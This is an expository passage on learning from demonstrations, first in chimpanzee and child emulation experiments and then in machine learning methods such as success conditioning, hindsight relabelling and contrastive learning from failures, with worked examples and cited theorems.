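The person can also specify which features count. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the goal can be a chosen part of the state, such as the positions of the furniture. The robot then does not have to match the time on the clock, but it also has no reason to keep the vase on the side table intact, as it would if it had to match the whole picture. A vision-language detector given the instruction "tidy the room" can use what people usually mean by those words. It would probably ignore the time and count a broken vase as a failure, though it may still misjudge whether the room is tidy.

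## Experiments with apes and children who see only results

Apes and young children can also adopt as a goal a result they have seen, and find their own way to reach it. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species think and learn, call this *emulation*. They reserve *imitation* for copying the demonstrator's bodily actions, a narrower sense than the word has in machine learning. A chimpanzee that watches another crack a nut by stamping on it, and then opens one with its teeth, may be emulating but is not imitating.

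*Goal emulation* means reproducing what the demonstrator intended, whether or not the demonstrator achieved it. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) describes an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff in which infants watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy dumbbell apart, with hands slipping off the ends. These infants pulled it apart as often as others who had watched the adult succeed.

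Imitation is hard to tell from emulation because most demonstrations show an action and its result together. In one experiment, chimpanzees watched a person twist a bolt before removing it from a box, and some of them twisted the bolt too. They might have copied the hand movement or learned only that the bolt turns.

### A tube that opens in two ways

Call and colleagues designed a task to separate the two. They made a tube by gluing two pieces of plastic pipe end to end and capping both ends. An observer could open it by taking off a cap or by breaking it in the middle, and could do either with several different movements. Fifty chimpanzees and 48 children aged about two and a half were each tested in one of four conditions. Trained chimpanzees demonstrated for the chimpanzees, and an adult demonstrated for the children. In the action-only condition, the demonstrator tried to open a tube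 that the researchers had secretly made impossible to open. In the end-state condition, the observers found two tubes already open. Each chimpanzee then had three minutes with an intact tube, and each child had one minute.

| Condition | Chimpanzees | What they did | Children | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action and result | 13 | Matched the place less often than the end-state group and more often than the action-only group, though neither difference was significant | 12 | Often opened the tube, and many used the adult's movement |
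| Action only | 12 | Tended to open the tube in the other place | 12 | Much the same as after a full demonstration |
| End state only | 12 | Tended to open the tube in the same place | 12 | Opened the tube less often |
| Neither | 13 | Mostly opened the tube anyway | 12 | Opened the tube less often |

The demonstrations affected where the chimpanzees opened the tube, but not how many opened it. Of the chimpanzees that succeeded, only 2 of 10 in the full demonstration condition and 1 of 8 in the action-only condition did so with the demonstrator's movement. The researchers estimated that chimpanzees that had seen no demonstrator would use that movement about as often by chance.

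If unsuccessful attempts are counted, 48% of the chimpanzees with any kind of information used the demonstrated movement at some point, compared with 15% of those with none. But the chimpanzees that had only found open tubes, and so had seen no movements to copy, used it about as often as the others with information. Knowing that the tube could be opened may have led them to try more things.

The children opened the tube more often if they had watched the adult, even if the adult had failed. They also copied the adult's style. The adult either twisted the cap with large wrist movements or bent the tube upwards with both thumbs, although neither was necessary. Call and colleagues report that 14 of 15 children copied the movement they saw, but this leaves out seven who neither twisted nor bent the tube. Twisting is also weak evidence of copying, since 13 of the 24 children who hadn't watched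 the adult twisted the cap too. Bending is better evidence, because 5 of the 12 children who saw it did it, compared with 1 of the 24 who hadn't watched the adult.

The children in the action-only condition had never seen the tube open. If they had learned only that it could be opened, the children who found open tubes should have done just as well. Call and colleagues conclude that the action-only children had understood what the adult was trying to do, which makes this goal emulation. The chimpanzees that tried the other place may also have understood the goal and chosen a better method, or they may have learned only that one part of the tube wouldn't open.

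The comparison between the species has limits. The tube was so easy for the chimpanzees that a demonstration could hardly improve their success rate. Most of the chimpanzees were also adult or nearly adult, whereas the children were toddlers, who pay less attention to results than older children do.

### Removing the demonstrator

In a *ghost condition*, the apparatus moves with no visible agent, usually because a researcher pulls a hidden line. The observer sees how the object moves but sees no action, so an observer that reproduces the movement must be emulating.

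In 2008, Lydia Hopper and colleagues tried this with a box whose door slid left or right to reveal food. All eight chimpanzees and all eight children in a ghost condition opened it, according to Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*. The door was easy to open, so a better test of copying is whether they pushed it in the direction they had seen it move. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, note that the chimpanzees matched that direction only on their first trial, and only if another chimpanzee had been present during the display. The chimpanzees copied more after watching another chimpanzee push the door.

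*Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* summarises two other tasks that gave different results. When chimpanzees had to lift or poke part of an apparatus to release food, they learned only from watching a trained chimpanzee. When a door could be pushed or pulled, two-year-old children matched the direction they had seen in a ghost display. Apes opened the door but didn't match the direction, whether they had watched a ghost display or another ape.

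A ghost condition usually removes more than the action, because the observer is often alone and no one appears to be pursuing a goal. In Hopper and colleagues' study of squirrel monkeys, none of the eight that watched a ghost display alone opened the sliding door. Without any demonstration, 54% of the monkeys in a group of 13 opened it, as did 28% of 14 monkeys housed in pairs. The monkeys in the ghost condition may therefore have failed because they were alone, rather than because they couldn't learn from the door's movement.

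### The floating peanut

Tennie and colleagues designed an experiment in which subjects had company and could see the goal, but could not see the action that achieved it. They put a peanut at the bottom of an upright tube 25 centimetres long, out of the chimpanzees' reach. A chimpanzee could get the peanut by collecting water in its mouth from a nearby drinker and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floated to the top. In an earlier study, only 7 of 44 chimpanzees had worked this out.

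The new experiment used 27 chimpanzees that had failed to solve the task by themselves. Thirteen watched another chimpanzee spit water into the tube and take the peanut. The other 14 watched a person pour water in from a bottle, after which a chimpanzee took the peanut. The second group had no bottle, so they had to think of spitting for themselves.

Five of the 13 chimpanzees that saw spitting solved the task, and so did 3 of the 14 that saw pouring. Both groups did significantly better than before the demonstrations. Extra practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because everyone who solved the task in the earlier study did so on the first or second trial. The two groups did not differ significantly, and Tennie and colleagues conclude that emulation could explain the successes in both.

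The three successes after pouring are good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from a result and supply the action themselves. The experiment is much weaker evidence that seeing the action gives no advantage. The success rates were 38% after spitting and 21% after pouring, and with so few animals, the data are compatible with anything from a 17-point advantage for pouring to a 51-point advantage for spitting.

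These chimpanzees also watched the water rise and bring up the peanut, so they saw more than a final state. In the earlier study, starting with some water in the tube hadn't helped. Tennie and colleagues leave open whether a completely full tube would have been enough.

### When seeing the result is enough

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if seeing an action helps more when the action is harder to discover. A chimpanzee that sees a door slide open needs only to push it. With the peanut, the hard part is thinking to add water, and a chimpanzee that has seen this work has only one obvious way to carry the water. Releasing food with a stick leaves more to work out, because the result shows that the food can come out but not how to hold the stick or where to put it.

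Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010), in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, suggest that demonstrations help only within a "copying zone". Apes can ignore the demonstration if a task is too easy and can't use it if the task is too hard. The researchers gave 74 two-year-olds and 36 apes various puzzle boxes that each opened in two ways. The children succeeded more often after a full demonstration than after seeing the box already open or seeing nothing. The apes did about equally well in every condition, and evidence that they copied the demonstrated method appeared only when the researchers averaged over several trials.

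Children also depend more on seeing the action when the task is difficult. In *Observational learning of tool use in children*, children attempting a complex task with tools were less successful after ghost displays than after watching someone do it.

Nut-cracking may be too hard for chimpanzees to learn from results alone. Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, gave 13 chimpanzees more and more information, and finally had a person show them how to crack nuts. None of them cracked a nut with a tool. However, their average age was 31, and some researchers think chimpanzees learn this skill only between about 3 and 10, so the failure doesn't show whether a younger chimpanzee would need to see the action.

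What chimpanzees copy also depends on whether they can see how an apparatus works. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward from a puzzle box, and included some useless actions in the demonstration. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees tended to leave out the useless actions. When it was opaque, they copied more of what they had seen, presumably because they couldn't tell which actions were needed. The children copied the useless actions in both cases.

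### Are chimpanzees mainly emulators?

Tennie and colleagues think that emulation could explain most or all of what wild chimpanzees learn from each other. On this view, every ape tradition consists of behaviour that a single ape could invent under the right conditions. Watching another ape makes the invention more likely, but each observer works out the actions for itself.

A direct test of this view is to reward an action that chimpanzees wouldn't normally try. In *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, the researchers trained a chimpanzee called Mawa to turn round, stand on all fours and press his back against a board that dispensed food. Eight chimpanzees watched him and seven others had no demonstration. The eight that watched did not copy him.

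In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues question the idea that children imitate and chimpanzees emulate. They point out that chimpanzees in ghost experiments failed to reproduce the movements that emulators are supposed to learn from. They also cite diffusion experiments, in which researchers teach one member of each group a different way to get food and watch whether it spreads. Whiten and van de Waal (2018) report in *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* that such techniques have spread through groups of apes and monkeys, and along chains in which each learner becomes the next one's model.

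Diffusion experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees have traditions, but weaker evidence that they imitate. When one group uses a stick to lift a block and another uses it to poke the block, the block moves differently in each group, so an observer could learn either technique from the block's movement. Chimpanzees also poke sticks into holes without being shown how. The ghost experiments are more of a problem for the emulation view, although some subjects may have failed because they had no company.

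Apes can learn to copy actions on command. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, describes two chimpanzees that, after months of training, copied nearly half the actions they were shown, and an orangutan that did better. But even apes raised or trained by people are much better at copying familiar actions than new ones. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the emulation view, in which untrained chimpanzees rarely copy unfamiliar movements but the demonstrator's actions can still affect what they do.

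### Judging whether the manner mattered

An observer who sees an odd action has to decide whether it was necessary. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király studied how infants do this in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002). They showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders. When the infants were later given the lamp, 69% of those who had seen her with free hands touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

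Gergely and colleagues took this to mean that infants consider the demonstrator's constraints. An adult with a blanket in her hands has an obvious reason to use her head, so an infant with free hands can ignore that detail. An adult who could have used her hands but didn't may have had a reason that the infant can't see. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites similar evidence that chimpanzees raised by people emulate more often when the reason for a movement is clear.

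Later experiments challenged this reading. Markus Paulus and colleagues, in *Imitation in Infancy* (2011), pointed out that the adult with free hands rested them on the table as she leaned forward. Infants need that support too, so they could copy her posture more easily than that of the adult holding the blanket. Their tests with 95 infants suggested that ease of copying mattered more than whether using the head was a sensible choice. In *Rethinking "Rational Imitation" in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Miriam Beisert and colleagues proposed that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were, the results were the opposite of what Gergely and colleagues' explanation predicts. Observers may still use constraints to judge which details matter, but the lamp experiment is not secure evidence that infants do so at 14 months.

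Older children often copy details they can see are unnecessary, as they did with Horner and Whiten's transparent box. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* cites studies that found it in adults and in several cultures, but not in other primates. A more recent review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, reports no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more sensitive to cultural conventions. Clinking glasses doesn't help anyone drink, for example, but a child who left it out would miss part of the custom.

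## Copying the attempts that succeeded

Suppose the courier's firm records the route of every delivery and whether the parcel arrived on time. A new courier could copy all the routes, as behaviour cloning does, or only the routes of the deliveries that were on time. Copying only the successes requires no model of the dynamics and no theory of what the first courier wanted, but it does require a log of both actions and outcome labels. The method also suits a learner's own attempts, since a learner knows what it did, and in many applications the demonstrator is an earlier version of the learner.

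### Success, return and hindsight

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the record. *Success conditioning* discards the failed attempts and runs behaviour cloning on the rest. With unlimited data, it gives the policy

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_0}(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\ \text{success}).$$

*Return conditioning* keeps every attempt. It trains a model to predict each action from the state and the return that the attempt went on to earn. The user then sets a high target return, and the learner takes the actions the model predicts. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2019 as *upside-down reinforcement learning*, so named because the return is an input instead of something to predict. The *Decision Transformer* of 2021 popularized the idea using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

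*Hindsight relabelling* also finds a use for attempts that missed their goal. If a robot sets out for one doorstep and ends up at another, its actions are a successful example of how to reach the second doorstep, and the learner can file them under that goal. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* trains a goal-conditioned policy on such examples by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')\big],$$

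where $g'$ is a state that the attempt reached after step $t$. Hindsight Experience Replay, an older method, relabels goals in the same way but then recomputes the rewards and runs ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What one round of copying does

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_0$, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi_0$ takes in $s$. By Bayes' rule,

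$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(a \mid s)\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Copying the successes therefore multiplies the probability of each action by its success rate divided by the average success rate, although the learner never estimates either rate.

If the courier uses both routes equally, the on-time rate is $V = 0.75$. The new probability of the short cut is $0.5 \times 0.9/0.75 = 0.6$, and the on-time rate becomes $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, a gain of 0.03, or 4% of the old rate.

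The same 4% appears in two other places. One is the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence, written $\chi^2$. To compute it, square the change in each action's probability, divide by the old probability and add up the results:

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.5} = 0.04.$$

The other is what Russo calls *action-influence*, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $Q$ to its mean, with actions drawn from $\pi_0$. The two success rates lie 0.15 either side of 0.75, which gives $(0.15/0.75)^2 = 0.04$. These quantities always agree, because Bayes' rule gives

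$$\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)}.$$

Averaging the square of the left side over $\pi_0$ gives the policy change, and averaging the square of the right side gives the action-influence.

Copying the punctual attempts also makes anything correlated with punctuality more common, because the label records only punctuality. If every crossing tramples the flowers, the new courier tramples them on 60% of mornings instead of 50%.

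### A guarantee, and why the gains can be tiny

In a problem with many steps, the 4% is the gain from changing one decision and then following the old policy. Changing the later decisions too cannot reduce this gain. Russo uses this to prove that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate from any state. If $I(s)$ is the action-influence in state $s$, the new success rate from $s$ is at least $(1 + I(s))\,V(s)$.

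Russo also proves that $\pi_+$ solves a *trust-region* problem, which means finding the largest improvement that doesn't move the policy too far from the one that produced the data. To a first approximation, the improvement is

$$\sum_s d_{\pi_0}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big),$$

where $d_{\pi_0}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ per attempt. The policy $\pi_+$ maximises this sum under the limit

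$$\sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s),$$

where $d^+$ counts visits in successful attempts only. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as TRPO and PPO also keep the new policy near the old one, but their users choose how near. With success conditioning, the data determine the limit.

The chi-squared divergence divides by $\pi_0(a)$, so it increases a lot when a rare action becomes more probable, but only a little when an action is dropped. Under a fixed limit on this divergence, an action with probability $\delta$ can rise only to about $\sqrt{\delta}$. A similar limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence would let it rise to about $1/\log(1/\delta)$. Leaving out constants, an action that the demonstrator takes once in 10,000 times could rise to 1% under the first limit and 11% under the second. By Bayes' rule, each round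 multiplies an action's probability by $Q/V$. Since $Q$ is at most 1, the probability can grow by at most a factor of $1/V$. If the demonstrator succeeds half the time, an action that always works but that the demonstrator takes 1% of the time rises only to 2%.

The gains are also small when the actions differ little. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A demonstrator that chooses them equally often succeeds half the time. After success conditioning, the policy chooses the better action with probability 0.505, and the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always taking the better action would give 0.505, so the update closes only 1% of the gap. More data wouldn't help, because this is the result with unlimited data. And if the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, the action-influence is zero and the policy doesn't change.

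This kind of failure is easy to detect because the developer can compute the policy change from the old and new policies, using states from the successful attempts, without any new trials. A change near zero means there was little to gain. However, the equality holds for exact conditioning, and Russo leaves open how reliable the measure is when large networks only approximate $\pi_+$.

### Repeating the update

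A learner can repeat the process by running its new policy and copying the attempts that succeed. If it takes only one small training step on each batch of attempts before collecting the next, this is equivalent to REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that moves a policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. Training for longer on each batch reduces the number of attempts needed, which is useful because attempts are often scarcer than computation.

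Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does, among policies that use only actions $\pi_0$ sometimes takes. Success rates never fall from one round to the next and can't exceed 1, so they settle at some limit. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate in that state. If the average in some state settled below the success rate of the best available action, this ratio would stay above 1 by a fixed margin for that action, and its probability would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The average must therefore approach the best action's success rate in every state. Only an optimal policy meets this condition, provided the problem is discounted or always ends.

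The argument only works if the best action has some probability at the start, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. A courier who has never gone through the neighbour's garden will never start, even if that is the fastest route. With limited data, the learner can also lose a good action that it rarely takes. If that action is missing from the recorded successes, its probability can drop to zero and stay there.

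For a single decision, each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates, so the courier's odds in favour of the short cut after $k$ rounds are $1.5^k$. The courier takes the short cut on 88% of mornings after five rounds and 98% after ten. If the success rates were 0.495 and 0.505, it would take 230 rounds to reach 99%.

Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate for a single decision generally takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, with a constant that grows without limit as the second-best action approaches the best. Brun and Sun also give a bound on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ that avoids this growth. For discounted problems with many steps, their bound is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ can be very large. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best action in every state is initially worth at least 0.5 out of a possible 1,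 the simplest form of the bound has $p \approx 98$. This bound is almost useless for predicting how fast the method is in practice, and Brun and Sun expect typical problems to go faster.

Standard methods that compute values explicitly need only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds for the same problems. Brun and Sun see an advantage in learning more slowly, because the policy changes gradually and keeps trying every action that sometimes works. Their results assume that the success rates are known exactly, so they don't establish how many attempts a learner needs in each round.

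### When success was luck

Copying successes can also make a learner worse if attempts are labelled as successes because of luck. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Every recorded attempt with a return of 10 was a gamble that succeeded, so a learner given a target return of 10 will gamble every time and average 2 instead of 5. The same mistake made risky firms look good in the earlier example, where the observer saw only the survivors.

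The guarantee still holds here, but for a different aim. If the demonstrator chose both actions equally often, copying the attempts that earned 10 doubles the chance of earning 10, from 10% to 20%. It also lowers the average return from 3.5 to 2. Other definitions of success do better:

| Definition of success | Probability of the safe action after copying | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No copying | 50% | 3.50 |
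| A return of 10 | 0% | 2.00 |
| A return of at least 5 | 83% | 4.50 |
| A return of $y$ counts as a success with probability $y/10$ | 71% | 4.14 |

The last row is Russo's way of turning returns into success bits without changing the aim. The probability of success is then proportional to the average return, so the guarantee covers the return itself. The threshold of 5 does better still, because it separates the two actions more sharply. Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. The first-order gain under a substitute label equals the gain under the faithful one, multiplied by

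$$\sqrt{\tilde I / I} \times \text{correlation},$$

where $\tilde I$ and $I$ are the action-influences under the two labels, and the correlation is between how good the actions look under each. For the threshold of 10, the correlation is $-1$ and the product is about $-2.3$, so a gain of 0.64 becomes a loss of 1.5.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that choosing a modest target doesn't fully solve the problem. In its example, a demonstrator chooses equally often among three actions: a safe one that always pays 1 and two gambles, one of which sometimes pays 1 but averages $-2.5$. A third of the attempts that earned 1 came from that gamble, so a learner that targets exactly 1 still takes it a third of the time and earns $-0.17$ on average.

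They also prove which targets a learner can reliably hit by copying. A target is unreliable if, at any point in an attempt, knowing that the attempt will hit it would improve a prediction of what the environment does next, even given all the states and actions so far. A return of 10 from a gamble is unreliable because knowing the return reveals how the gamble turns out.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each attempt with the average return of similar attempts. A network sorts the attempts into clusters. It is trained to form clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict the environment's next state. The clusters therefore describe what the agent did and leave out its luck. ESPER then labels each attempt with its cluster's average return and trains a return-conditioned policy on those labels. In the example with the safe 5, all the gambles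 are labelled 2 and the safe attempts are labelled 5, so asking the policy for the highest label produces the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks that involve chance, where 1.0 is the highest average score possible. They compared it with an ordinary Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns values. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
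| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best results, so the Decision Transformer's low scores don't come from a badly chosen target. The problem didn't show up in earlier tests because they mostly used deterministic or nearly deterministic environments, where repeating the actions of a good attempt gives a good result again. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the policies these methods learn, and those policies' values, are continuous at deterministic dynamics. A small enough amount of randomness therefore changes them only slightly.

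Luck causes a milder problem even when the label is right. A courier who slips in the mud seldom arrives on time, so the successful record contains few examples of what to do after slipping. A new courier who copies the recorded actions can't reproduce the luck, and will slip more often than couriers did in the successful attempts. This does no harm if the copying is exact. If it is imperfect, Russo bounds the resulting change in the success rate by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess error in predicting the recorded actions and $M$ is the largest factor by which the new policy visits some state more often than the successful attempts did. In deterministic environments $M = 1$. This includes a language model writing text, since each word it picks is added to the text.

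### Why relabelled goals can make a policy worse

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that hindsight relabelling can lower performance, even with unlimited data and perfect training. This seems to contradict Russo's guarantee.

A robot throws newspapers onto two neighbouring doorsteps. Each throw lands on the doorstep it was aimed at with probability 0.8, and otherwise on the other one. The robot starts with the best policy, which is to always aim at the house its owner names, and the owner names both houses equally often. The robot then relabels its throws by where they landed and is retrained to copy them. Of the papers that landed on the left, 80% came from throws aimed left and 20% from throws aimed right. The retrained robot therefore aims left only 80% of the time when asked for the left, and its success rate falls from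 0.8 to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting the method into two steps. Relabelling first pools the attempts at every goal, which amounts to averaging the policies for the different goals:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_g \beta(a \mid s, g)\,p(g \mid s).$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s,g)$ is the old policy for goal $g$, and $p(g \mid s)$ is how often an agent in state $s$ was pursuing that goal. Copying the attempts that reached $g$ then multiplies this average by each action's relative success at reaching $g$. This second step, called success conditioning, always helps, but the averaging can lower performance by more than the second step raises it. In the example Eysenbach and colleagues use for their proof, performance drops by about 13%.

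Both results are therefore correct, but their baselines differ. Russo's guarantee is relative to the policy that produced the pooled record. In the newspaper example, that policy aims left half the time and puts half its papers on the left doorstep. The new policy raises that share from 0.5 to 0.68, a gain of 36%, which equals the action-influence, $(0.3/0.5)^2$. The loss appears only relative to the robot's earlier behaviour when asked for the left.

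Repeating the process doesn't help this robot. The pooled throws are always half left and half right, so every round gives the same 80%. A worse robot that aimed at the requested house 70% of the time would also move to 80% and stay there. Eysenbach and colleagues construct other cases where performance falls with every round.

If the user cares about only one outcome, the solution is to collect data only while pursuing that outcome. There is then nothing to average, and repeated exact updates reach the best policy. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy to copy the pooled record without any goals and use it to cancel the averaging:

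$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \beta(a \mid s,g)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)}{\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

The fraction measures how much more common an action is among attempts that reached $g$ than among all attempts. The perfect robot now stays perfect, and the 70% robot moves to 90% in one round. A proof that this approaches the best policy also requires the learner to discard attempts made for one goal that would have been much more or less likely under the policy for the goal they reached. In experiments, the learner could skip this step.

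On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the choice of goals. The standard tasks may be easy for relabelling. Averaging does no harm if different goals lead the agent through different states, and it can help if the goals require similar actions, because the learner then has more data for each decision.

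### What the failures add

Success conditioning ignores any failures in the record. Without them, nobody can tell whether a route appears often because it is reliable or because it was tried often. If the record includes late deliveries, the new courier can calculate that the short cut works 90% of the time and the path 60%, and take the short cut every morning. Calculating these rates is easy for a single decision with plenty of data. In problems with many steps, many states appear in only one attempt, so researchers have looked for ways to use failures without estimating every success rate.

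Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, study one that is common in training language models. It adds a *contrastive* term to success conditioning, which pushes the probability of an action from a successful attempt above that of an action from a failed one in the same state. The learner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\Big\{0,\ \delta - \log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi(a^- \mid s)}\Big\}\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a^+ \mid s)\big],$$

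where $a^+$ comes from a success, $a^-$ from a failure, $\delta$ is the margin the learner tries to put between them, and $\lambda$ is the weight on copying successes. A second version replaces each probability in the fraction by its ratio to the old one, $\pi/\pi_0$, so that the margin measures the change from the old policy.

For a single decision, both versions do at least as well as success conditioning if $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are large enough. They do strictly better if the actions that sometimes succeed have different success rates. In the courier example, if the courier uses the routes equally often, $\delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$ give a policy that takes the short cut on 70% of mornings, compared with 60% when copying only the successes.

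A margin that is too small has the opposite effect. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0$, use of the short cut rises only to 55% of mornings. The first version can even do worse than the old policy. If the courier already takes the short cut on 80% of mornings, training with $\delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ reduces this to 73%. This happens because luck makes some comparisons misleading, as when the path was on time one morning and the short cut was late on another. Comparisons that favour the short cut stop affecting the policy once the margin is met, while the misleading ones keep pushing it towards the path. The second version avoids this, and Sarangi and Sinha prove that it never does worse than $\pi_0$, for any settings and any number of steps.

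The advantage over success conditioning doesn't always hold in longer problems. Sarangi and Sinha construct one where success conditioning beats both versions for every margin and every finite weight. The training adjusts the policy at each state separately, using success rates under the old policy, but an action's success also depends on what the new policy does afterwards.

In theory, failures also add nothing if each action either always succeeds or always fails. This is true of answers to a mathematics problem when the learner treats each whole answer as one action. A policy that copies the correct answers exactly is then always right. Practical training on correct reasoning falls well short of that ideal, so this result doesn't settle whether failures help there.

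In an experiment with a system that finds passages in a collection of 8.84 million, both contrastive versions beat success conditioning, which learns from successes only. Starting from an early version of the system, success conditioning raised the average reward from 0.530 to 0.647, and contrastive training, which also uses failures, raised it to 0.684. Starting from the final version, success conditioning raised it from 0.631 to 0.695, and contrastive training raised it to 0.723. The contrastive results are the best of 45 combinations of settings, whereas success conditioning had no such settings to tune. Another model supplied the rewards, so the gains don't show that people would judge the results to be better.

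The robot trials in *EndoRSI* (2026) show a much larger difference. An endoscopic robot first succeeded at a physical insertion task in 2 of 21 trials, then in 8, 14 and 17 after successive updates. In the first update, the robot learned to copy only the two successes. Later updates also used failed attempts to teach it when to stop pushing forward. A separate series of robots that learned only from their own successes never succeeded in more than 3 of 21 trials. But the developers also changed the robot's instructions between updates, and the jump from 2 to 8 came before they had used any failures, so learning from failures can't explain the whole improvement.

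### Counting a missed goal as a miss

Hindsight relabelling also discards information about failures. When a robot sets out for point B and reaches point C, the learner records a success for C but does not record that the same actions failed to reach B. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that uses both outcomes. It estimates the probability that an action leads to a given goal. For the goals that the attempt reached, training pushes this estimate towards 1. For the goal that the robot was pursuing, training pushes it towards a score for how close the final state came to that goal.

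That score needs a measure of closeness, and straight-line distance would be misleading for two points separated by a wall. The learner therefore trains a second network to recognise states that occur within a few steps of each other in the same attempt. Points on opposite sides of a wall rarely do, so the network treats them as far apart.

In a navigation task with an obstacle, learning from both relabelled and original goals worked better than using either alone. The learner got stuck when it used only relabelled goals. It improved slowly when it used only original goals, because early attempts rarely come close to their goals and give it little to copy.

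The difference is clearest when a learner starts with a bad habit. Zhang and colleagues first trained a simulated agent briefly to move right whatever its goal, then asked it to reach goals in every direction. With ordinary goal-conditioned supervised learning, the agent never recovered, because each rightward trip became a successful example of reaching some point on the right and so reinforced the habit. With the corrective signal, it recovered almost completely. The contrastive learner from the earlier discussion of goals also recovered, although it does not use the goals the agent missed.

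The method was less robust to random movements. When the researchers replaced 7.5% of an agent's actions with random ones, the agent barely improved during training. All the tests were in simulation, mostly in two dimensions.

A learner of this kind can also account for things the goal leaves out, if someone labels them. In one test, Zhang and colleagues marked a danger zone and, during training, set the target to zero for any action that would enter it, whatever the goal. Most versions of the trained agent then reached their goals while staying out of the zone's centre, even after the researchers turned off all enforcement. A robot courier could learn to avoid the flowers in the same way, but only if someone had recorded the crossings and labelled them as failures.

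## Matching a demonstrator from correct answers alone

A book of model solutions to mathematics problems gives one good solution to each problem and no bad ones, although many other solutions would also earn full marks. Developers of language models use such data in *supervised fine-tuning*, where they train a model on questions paired with good answers.

Joshi and colleagues study what a learner can learn from such data. Questions $x$ come from a fixed distribution, and the demonstrator answers each with $y$ drawn from its policy $\tilde\pi(y \mid x)$. An unknown reward function $r(x,y)$ scores answers between 0 and 1, but the learner never receives a score, even for its own answers. Its answers to new questions must score almost as well as the demonstrator's, but they can be in any style.

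### Assumptions about the student or about the marking

Memorising the demonstrator's answers doesn't help with new questions, so the learner has to make an assumption. It could assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class $\Pi$, or that the reward function, which scores answers, belongs to a small class $\mathcal{R}$. Joshi and colleagues prove that the assumption about the reward function is strictly weaker when the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that it gives only answers with the highest possible score.

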